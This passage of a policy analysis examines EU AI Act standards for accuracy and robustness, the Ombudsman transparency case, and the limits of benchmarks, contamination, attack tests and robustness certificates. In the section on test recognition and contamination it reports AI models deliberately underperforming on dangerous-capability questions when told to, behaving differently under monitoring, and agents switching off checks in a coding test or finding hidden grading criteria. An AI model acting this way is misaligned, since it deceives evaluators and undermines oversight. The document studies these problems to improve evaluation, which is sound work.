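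The difficulty of the first argument depends on what justification the standard requires. If a few paragraphs of explanation are enough, the provider can justify almost any choice. If the provider must show, with data from real use, that applicants with high scores go on to do the job well, the process standard requires more evidence of validity than many fixed tests do.

The scope of the presumption also depends on Annex Z, the table that links a standard's clauses to the law. The European Commission asks for accuracy standards to support Article 15(3), which requires providers to declare their metrics and levels of accuracy in the instructions for use. A process standard can cover that duty well. But the Commission also wants the standards to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, which is the duty in Article 15(1). If Annex Z lists only Article 15(3), the provider still has to prove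 that its level is appropriate. If it also lists Article 15(1), authorities will have to presume that the level is appropriate because the provider followed the standard's process.

Process standards have advantages when measurements are immature. They don't give a poor metric legal force, and a provider can adopt a better one as soon as it appears. They also work well with the Act's documentation rules, which, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe them, require a provider to list its metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. An authority can therefore see what the provider considered and what it left out. But the authority has to judge each choice separately, and customers will struggle to compare two systems whose providers measured different things.

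### How JTC 21 settles open questions

JTC 21 works by consensus, which in standardisation means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point. This works well for agreeing on the shape of a plug, where almost any common answer is better than none. It is less suited to deciding whether a test is valid, which depends on evidence, not on what members will accept. When experts disagree about two metrics, the easiest compromise is often to include both and let the provider choose. Consensus therefore probably favours process standards, even where the evidence supports a firmer answer.

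The standards work has also been slow. In 2024, the JRC wrote that agreeing on new projects and their scope had often tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. In December 2025, the working group on risk management was still dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to ETUC. The Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. This shortage is a particular concern for accuracy and robustness, since JTC 21 may lack people who can judge whether a familiar test is valid.

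Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025. They included representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses, and groups such as Equinet. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee's work. The European Commission replied by citing a 2025 survey of JTC 21's experts, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

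That figure is not conclusive, because the survey was a questionnaire and the category of "independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies. For this reason, Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission cannot check, because the list of members on the committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

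The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude experts from companies that provide AI systems. This is a fair point, since the people who build such systems often know best how they fail, but the same companies benefit from standards that let them choose their own metrics. Shrishak doubted that standards bodies have either the expertise or the incentive to protect fundamental rights. The EU does fund some counterweight to industry, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC, though these sums cover all their standards work, not just AI.

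### The Ombudsman's case

Outsiders can rarely find out why JTC 21 preferred one method to another. The committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with participants, as the European Ombudsman noted when she opened the case. CEN and CENELEC's rules also restrict working documents to participating bodies, and under the code of conduct experts must not reveal who said what without consent. CEN and CENELEC point out that JTC 21 has a public website and newsletter, which is more than most committees offer, but these report the progress of a draft and not the arguments behind it.

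Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, questioned the Commission and obtained documents to inspect, including some from the standards bodies, according to the Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

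On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a decision that cleared the Commission of maladministration but encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She also noted that the Commission was working to increase the participation of civil society. The effect may be modest, because her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which had already told her that the standards bodies' rules of procedure are an internal matter for them.

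Greater openness would be especially useful for measurement, because researchers who could read why the committee included a metric could check the evidence behind it.

### Speeding up the late drafts

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that the formal vote could be skipped if the enquiry result was positive.

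In that case, JTC 21 would address the comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, though it would start work on that version immediately after the first is published. If a researcher shows during the enquiry that a procedure in prEN 18229-2 lets unreliable systems pass, but the national members approve the draft anyway and JTC 21 skips the formal vote, the first published version will still contain the fault. The Commission could refuse to cite that version, but this would further delay a standard that is already late.

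The Commission told the November 2025 plenary that it would assess each requested standard before the public enquiry, to catch problems sooner. It had already found that the cybersecurity draft did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and ETUC reported that the drafting team had begun a comprehensive rewrite. So the Commission does send weak drafts back, even under time pressure. It is less clear whether it could recognise an invalid robustness test, since experts may disagree about which tests are valid.

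EN 18286, on quality management, was ready in time, but prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18281 will miss the target date. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three days before the planned publication of prEN 18281, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request.

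## How much a passed AI test proves

A pass under a cited standard has the same legal effect whether the test is good or bad. Its value as evidence depends on how often systems that fall short of the requirement pass anyway. No one seems to have published that rate for the tests that providers of high-risk systems will use, partly because the standards are unfinished. The closest evidence comes from research on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of this research concerns language models, so it applies best to high-risk systems built on them and less well to, for example, a small classifier that a provider tests on its customer's own records.

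### What benchmark designers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of validity in 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Then 29 experts selected the final 445 and recorded what the designers of each benchmark wanted to measure, how they chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what evidence they gave for their conclusions.

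Benchmark designers defined the concept they wanted to measure in 78.2% of the articles. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as often happens with concepts like "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The designers justified the benchmark's validity in some way in 53.4% of the articles, and used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results in only 16.0%.

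Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from easily available datasets. Bean and colleagues cite questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

These figures describe what designers reported, and a test can be valid even if nobody wrote down why. The experts also had to make difficult judgements. On the 46 articles that two of them reviewed, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. Some benchmarks did fairly well. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning as a whole.

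In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) draw a harsher conclusion from the same review. They call many benchmarks "largely useless" because evidence for their validity is lacking. This goes too far, because a test that nobody has validated may still work. But if a legal presumption requires authorities to accept a pass unless they can disprove it, someone should first have shown that the test works.

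*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by JRC researchers of about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024, takes a more moderate view. It sorts the criticisms into nine groups. Some concern the tests themselves, which can have badly documented data, weak validity and a narrow focus on English text. Others concern the people who use them. For example, companies have commercial reasons to seek high scores, and a benchmark can become the usual choice because a famous paper used it.

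One example comes from medicine, where many high-risk systems will operate. A model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The model scored highest on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and who therefore needed it least.

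Eriksson and colleagues found their studies by following references from well-known critiques, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks but not to how often it does. They conclude, in a view that is their own and not the Commission's official position, that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the assurances that policymakers want. They also doubt that regulators need standardised benchmarks, and would prefer standardised methods for judging whether a benchmark deserves trust. JTC 21 could in principle write such methods into a process standard.

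### Tests of the same property that disagree

If two thermometers in the same room read 15 and 25 degrees, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the true temperature. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks by running 53 language models on them. Seventeen benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. They dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

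When two benchmarks both tested bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between their scores was often close to zero or negative, so a model could rank near the top on one bias test and near the bottom on another. If a standard lets providers choose their own metrics, a provider could try several such tests and report the one on which its system does best.

Capability tests agreed with each other much better, but rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. Perhaps all these tests mostly measure general ability, and some safety tests may too. For example, the accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

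The way a test is scored also mattered. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues calculated how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement between two tests. Format had about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to whether or not a language model graded the test, its weight was 0.526 and a shared concept no longer increased agreement. Two tests can therefore agree simply because they use the same kind of grader.

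Desai and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't prove that any particular test is invalid, because bias may be several things that each need their own test. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that need not go together. In some cases the benchmark results were also as expected. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of "over-refusal", which check whether a model turns down harmless requests. The main results held for models released both before and after October 2024.

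But the kinder interpretation is also a problem for a presumption of conformity. If bias is several properties, passing one bias test is evidence about only one of them. Annex Z would have to list only that property, and the provider would have to prove the rest.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of tests later used to evaluate them. This is called contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately added test questions to training data, the models memorised them and scored higher as a result. The effect was greater for larger models and when the questions were repeated more often.

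*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that this happens in released models. The researchers gave questions from 20 benchmarks to four public base models, the raw models that other developers build on, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

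The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the average scores. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first to last among the four models. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's lost only 1.5 and 1.3. This correction may be too harsh, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, or too mild, since it catches only the questions that a model reproduces. Still, the two small losses show that developers can largely avoid the problem.

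There are similar signs in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded 83.8% of the time on 89 familiar coding tasks, but 68.0% of the time after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Another test was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the same model to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, although the instructions did not mention them.

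A provider can report an inflated test score without knowing it. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's base model and tests it in good faith on published questions. If the base model was trained on those questions, the score is too high, and the company may have no way to find out. Test questions printed in a standard would soon end up in training data too, because people can request cited standards under the EU's rules on access to documents.

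One remedy is to keep the test data secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Secret test data is hard to combine with self-assessment, which the AI Act prescribes for most listed uses, because a company that tests its own system has access to the test data. The company can keep that data out of training, but no outsider checks this before the system is sold.

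Secret questions also don't stop a system from finding another way to pass. NIST found agents that searched the internet for solutions, and others that switched off the checks in a coding test.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats this as a threat to validity because real users won't supply the same cues. The network, whose ten members include the EU and the United States, advises testers to report any case in which a model mentions that it is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network regards measuring this as an open research question.

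It is unclear how often models affect test results by hiding abilities or behaving differently when monitored. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities. The models did so and kept their normal scores on harmless questions. This shows that a developer could make a model hide an ability, but not that models often do so unprompted. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also cover experiments comparing models' behavior with and without monitoring. They warn that such results depend on the particular prompts and on what the model learned in training, and should not be used as general rates.

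The main worry for conformity assessment is that a system may behave better under test than in use. This probably won't happen with a simple program that scores job applications by a formula. It is more plausible for a chatbot or agent, especially when the test looks artificial. Caban cites a comparison in which simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Swapping one simulator for another changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Nobody showed that the agents noticed the difference between simulated and real customers, but a system able to recognise a test would have had many cues.

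### What a pass is worth

A calculation with illustrative figures, not estimates for any real test, shows how much these weaknesses matter. Suppose providers submit 1,000 systems, of which 700 are adequate and 300 are not. A strict test and a lax test each pass 90% of the adequate systems, or 630. The strict test also passes 40% of the inadequate ones, and the lax test passes 80%.

| | Strict test | Lax test |
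|---|---|---|
| Adequate systems that pass | 630 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Inadequate systems that pass | 120 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| All systems that pass | 750 | 870 |
| Chance that a system which passes is adequate | 84% | 72% |
| Chance that a system which fails is inadequate | 72% | 46% |

Before testing, a system has a 70% chance of being adequate. A pass on the strict test raises it to 84%, while a pass on the lax test raises it only to 72%. The legal effect is the same in both cases. If a cited standard contains the lax test, authorities have to presume that all 870 systems that pass it comply, even though they have learned almost nothing from the test. The lax test is also unfair to providers, since more than half of the systems that fail it are adequate.

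Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result. The odds that a system is adequate start at 700 to 300, or 2.33. A pass multiplies them by the pass rate of adequate systems divided by the pass rate of inadequate ones. For the strict test this is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, which gives odds of 5.25, or a probability of 84%. For the lax test it is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which gives odds of 2.63, or 72%. Reliability does not appear in the formula. A test can give the same result every time and still pass 80% of inadequate systems.

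The chance that a passing system is adequate also depends on the share of systems that were adequate before testing. If only 300 of the 1,000 systems were adequate, that chance would be 49% after the strict test and 33% after the lax one. Authorities would then have to presume that every passing system complied, even though most did not. For a new kind of product, the starting share may be unknown.

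We also can't tell from the studies above whether real AI tests are more like the strict test or the lax one. To measure how many inadequate systems pass, researchers need another way to identify them, such as results from actual use. Only 31.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. But contamination and test recognition both tend to make tests more like the lax one, because they help inadequate systems pass. Careless design has the same effect. On one benchmark that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

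A second test can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A system that passes two independent tests, each as good as the strict one, has a 92% chance of being adequate. But if both tests have the same fault, passing the second may add very little evidence. Desai and colleagues found a format effect, which suggests that two tests graded by the same language model may be far from independent.

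Tests can also lose their value over time. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly "saturated", meaning that the best systems all scored about the same. This is a problem only if those systems still differ in use, because the test then passes good and bad systems alike. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), by 2023 one popular test of toxic language could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

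### What an imperfect test can still do

Defenders of early standards can reply that even a weak test catches the worst systems. The calculation supports them if most of the inadequate systems that pass are near misses. Suppose that 60 of the 300 inadequate systems are dangerously bad and 240 fall slightly short. The lax test could pass 6 of the dangerous systems and 234 of the others, still 240 in all. Dangerous systems would then fall from 6% of those submitted to 0.7% of those that pass, which is a large benefit even though the test barely changes the chance that a system is fully adequate.

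This is a good reason to require the test, but a weaker reason to presume that a system which passes meets the whole requirement, since 240 of the systems that pass do not. The argument also depends on dangerous systems getting low scores. But the X-ray model that relied on chest drains got a high score, and so would a contaminated model that had memorised the answers.

The other argument for early standards is that a common test makes companies' claims comparable, which they often are not at present. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5%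 threshold in 51.9% of cases.

A standard could fix much of this fairly quickly, before anyone has validated the test, by prescribing the settings and requiring providers to publish them. Comparisons can also stay accurate despite some errors that would make a pass mark unreliable, just as a bathroom scale that is 3 kg out still ranks people correctly. But the ranking has to reflect the property being tested. The results of Desai and colleagues are fairly encouraging on this point for general ability, although for many safety properties the ranking depends on which test the provider uses.

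### What the measurement bodies advise

Public measurement bodies acknowledge these limits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". It says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. In a NIST report the following month, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found that some existing ways of analysing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty or rest on unnoticed assumptions.

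NIST has since put more emphasis on tests for specific purposes. In August 2026 it published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Like the JRC's preference for horizontal standards, this approach makes results harder to compare. NIST researchers also see a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use, as well as test them beforehand.

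The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to define what they want to measure, explain why the test is relevant to real applications, and check automated grades against human ones. It warns that automation favours what machines can score easily. It says automated tests can be particularly valuable "as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review". The illustrative calculation supports much the same role for a lax test that catches dangerous systems.

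The network points out that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from the property under test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for tests to be reproducible and "appropriate". The EU therefore explicitly requires validity in evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models, but apparently not in the tests that would give high-risk systems a presumption of conformity.

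## Measuring accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is easier to measure than robustness because a tester can compare a system's answers with the right ones, where right answers exist. Robustness is how well the system performs when conditions change, so the tester also has to decide which changes to test.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate their four choices (the metric, the balance between metrics, the test data and the threshold) with AI that detects melanoma in pictures of moles. They start with an app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy". They point out that melanoma is so rare that a system that never reported it could score about as well.

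Suppose 100,000 people use such an app and 2 in every 1,000 have melanoma. A system that always answers "no" is wrong only about the 200 people with melanoma, so it is 99.8% accurate. A useful detector might find 90% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and clear 95% of the healthy people (its specificity). It finds 180 melanomas but also raises 4,990 false alarms. It classifies 94,990 people correctly, so it is 95.0% accurate, and only 180 of its 5,170 alarms, about 3.5%, are correct.

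The table also includes a detector that raises alarms less readily, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

| | Always "no" | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 200 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
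| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 499 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Precision | no alarms | 3.5% | 19.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 79.8% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The always-"no" system has the best accuracy, the sensitive detector has the best balanced accuracy, and the cautious detector has the best F1 score. All three metrics are in common use.

The useless system scores higher on accuracy because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. One remedy is to give missed cancers more weight. If one missed melanoma counts as much as U false alarms, the total penalty is 200U for the always-"no" system and 20U + 4,990 for the sensitive detector. The two are equal when U is about 28. Anyone who thinks that missing a melanoma is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary examination should prefer the detector. Statistics can't determine what U should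 be, and, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, it is controversial to weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

The second choice is how to balance several metrics. The F1 score is one of a family of F-scores in which the provider can give sensitivity more weight by raising a setting, β. In this example, the sensitive detector gets a higher F-score than the cautious one only when β is above about 6.5, which few readers of the technical documentation would guess. The provider can instead report sensitivity and precision separately, but must then set a minimum for each. Setting these minimums still involves a value judgement, but an authority can see it.

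The third choice is the test data. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have melanoma, 82% of the sensitive detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 3.5% among the general public, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A provider that tests in the clinic and sells to the public would therefore report a very misleading figure for precision. A random sample of the public, however, would contain too few melanomas to measure sensitivity precisely. Among 10,000 people there would be only about 20, and if the detector found 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 70% to 97%.

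Melanoma also looks different in different populations. A test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients but include very few Black women, and so hide poor performance on them. If the data contain several pictures of each patient, the developer should usually put all of a patient's pictures in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the system recognises patients it has already seen.

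The last step is to set the threshold, which depends on what the system is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could perform less well. This leaves open whether to compare the system with the average dermatologist or the best one. A wholly new use has no existing performance to compare with, so somebody has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

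### Robustness of what, and to what

There is even less agreement on what robustness means. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a provider has to specify two things before anyone can test for it.

A claim that an AI system is robust should specify what must remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). A filter that selects videos for children must above all keep letting through only harmless videos, even if it blocks some good ones. A shop that uses a system to detect shoplifters may care more about continuing to catch most of them and put up with false alerts. The changes to withstand also depend on the use. A self-driving car needs protection against people who deliberately try to fool it, but an epidemiologist's forecasting model may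 not. If a provider calls its system robust without specifying both, an authority has nothing definite to check.

Tamponi and colleagues divide the changes into adversarial ones, designed to mislead the system, and natural ones, such as noise, bad weather or a different hospital scanner. The AI Act instead covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness in Article 15(4), and inputs designed to cause mistakes under cybersecurity in Article 15(5). A provider could therefore pass every test in a robustness standard and still have no presumption of conformity for what researchers call adversarial robustness. That presumption might have to come from the cybersecurity standard, whose draft the Commission found inadequate.

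### Why attack tests flatter a system

The usual measure of adversarial robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a system still gets right under the worst allowed change to the input. For n test cases, it is

(1/n) × the sum over all cases i of [ the minimum of c(x′, yᵢ) over every x′ in B(xᵢ) ]

Here B(xᵢ) is the set of allowed versions of input xᵢ, and c is 1 if the system gives the right answer yᵢ for the version x′ and 0 otherwise. A case scores 0 if the system gets even one allowed version wrong.

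Nobody can try every version of an image, so testers use attacks, procedures that search for a version the system gets wrong. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered images right, and a first attack makes it fail on 300 of those 900. Measured robust accuracy is then 60%. If a second attack causes failures on 150 of the remaining 600, it falls to 45%. A third attack might lower it further but could not raise it, because an image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Any finite set of attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on the robust accuracy for those images, and in this example the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 45%.

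The bound gives providers an incentive to test weakly, because a careless test can overstate the system's robustness but can understate it only through chance in the selection of images.

Published scores have repeatedly fallen for this reason. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that researchers first reported robust accuracy under a single attack with fixed settings. Others then found that some defences scored well by hiding information the attack relied on, without removing the underlying weakness. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks, the scores of many supposedly reliable models fell significantly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis whose summary includes the instruction "No hedging", puts the drop at more than 10 percentage points for over 50 models. This is probably too sweeping, as drops of that size seem to have been common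 but not universal.

Robustness tests can still be unreliable despite better tools. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many tests use mismatched models, unverified software and unequal computing budgets, which can create "a false sense of security". They built a system for ranking attacks to help testers choose the most effective ones. Using stronger attacks should tighten the upper bound on a model's robustness, but cannot establish the exact value.

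Even a small reduction in testing can raise a model's score. To reduce computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's usual attacks and cut the number of search steps from 100 to 40. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. The paper discloses this and treats every model the same way, so its comparison between models is fair. With a legal pass mark, however, the same reduction could pass a model that would fall just short under the full test.

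*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used deliberately mislabelled examples, planted in the training data, as worst-case probes. The probes revealed systematic weaknesses that standard evaluation had missed, including in models with mathematical certificates.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a system's answer to a particular input will not change as long as the input stays within a stated distance of the original. Unlike the result of an attack test, that guarantee cannot be broken by a later attack. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to produce certificates. Exact methods trace ranges of possible values through the model, but they restrict its design and need a great deal of computation for large models. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the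 model's most frequent answer. It works with almost any model, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

With smoothing, the guaranteed distance is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning answer, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

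How much change a distance of 0.64 allows depends on the kind of change. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Making all of them brighter by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of about 1.5, well outside the guarantee. But the guarantee covers changing a single value by 160 steps. The system may still handle the brighter image well, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Cullen and colleagues give rotation as another change that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover. Mathematicians chose these distances partly for convenience, and real changes to an image, such as those caused by rain, don't necessarily fall within the certified distance.

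A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a model that always returns the same answer, which would get a certificate for every input but be useless. The always-"no" melanoma system is such a model, and its robust accuracy is 99.8% against any change to the input.

They conclude that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". That warning is fair for a buyer who sees only the word "certified", but too harsh when a tester counts only the cases where the answer is both right and certified. The share of such cases is a lower bound on robust accuracy because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

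Attacks and certificates can therefore be combined if both concern the same model and the same allowed changes. If attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 45% and certificates show that it is at least 30%, the system meets a required minimum of 25% and misses one of 50%. These results do not establish whether it meets a minimum of 40%.

### Artificial fog and real fog

For natural changes, testers usually care about average rather than worst-case performance. They take a list of corruptions, such as blur, noise or artificial snow, apply each to the test images and average the results. The average depends on which corruptions are listed and how each is weighted. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can be certain how often such corruptions occur in the real world.

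Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, so it would be useful if they predicted performance in real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took models that label every part of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and compared the models' scores under 15 artificial corruptions, at medium severity, with those on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

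| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues consider artificial corruptions a reliable substitute for real ones overall, though not for every condition. The average result supports using them to compare models, but artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. A test's resemblance to the real condition is therefore a poor guide to its validity, and someone has to check each corruption against real data.

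An artificial test can rank models correctly and still be wrong about which ones meet a pass mark, for example if every model scores 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking can also change with the strength of a corruption, such as a loss of contrast, and that an overall average hides this.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The main international series on the subject, ISO/IEC 24029, covers only neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of methods. The Commission has not cited any part of the series under the AI Act.

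Part 2 is about mathematical proof. ISO (2023) requires anyone who wants to prove that a network is stable to specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold. The result is a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive". Most such proofs are local, meaning they cover small changes to one example, such as rotating a picture of a car by up to five degrees. A global proof covers every possible input. Global proofs are more practical where the inputs have a clear meaning and known limits, as in aircraft collision-avoidance systems, than for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

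Part 3 covers statistical tests. ISO lists it as a draft whose enquiry vote has closed. The draft (ISO, 2025) requires an organisation to describe where it will use the system, list the changes the system should withstand and justify its thresholds. The organisation must test the system against each change separately where possible, and also against meaningful combinations of changes. After deployment, it must keep collecting representative data and check them against the same thresholds.

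The draft contains no numerical thresholds. The organisation sets its own before the assessment, based on the task, the context and good practice. If it has not set them when the project starts, it may do so during development, in light of how well the system is performing. This is realistic for a new technology, but it lets a provider choose its thresholds after seeing roughly how well its system performs.

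One of the draft's methods counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than a set threshold between normal and difficult conditions. With a maximum drop of 8 points, a system that falls from 95% to 85% fails and one that falls from 70% to 65% passes, although the first is much better in difficult conditions. The always-"no" system would pass easily. A separate accuracy requirement might catch these cases, but a minimum score in the difficult conditions would be simpler.

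For two of the more theoretical methods, the draft advises using the results only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment. The clause on adversarial robustness, a single short paragraph, has no such warning. It suggests measuring how often the system errs when changes stay below a fixed maximum, and names two long-established attacks as examples. It doesn't explain that the result is only a bound, or require testers to try stronger attacks.

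### What Spain's authority advises

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published non-binding guides to help providers until harmonised standards are available. It expects prEN 18229-2, the draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, to become the basis for assessing both.

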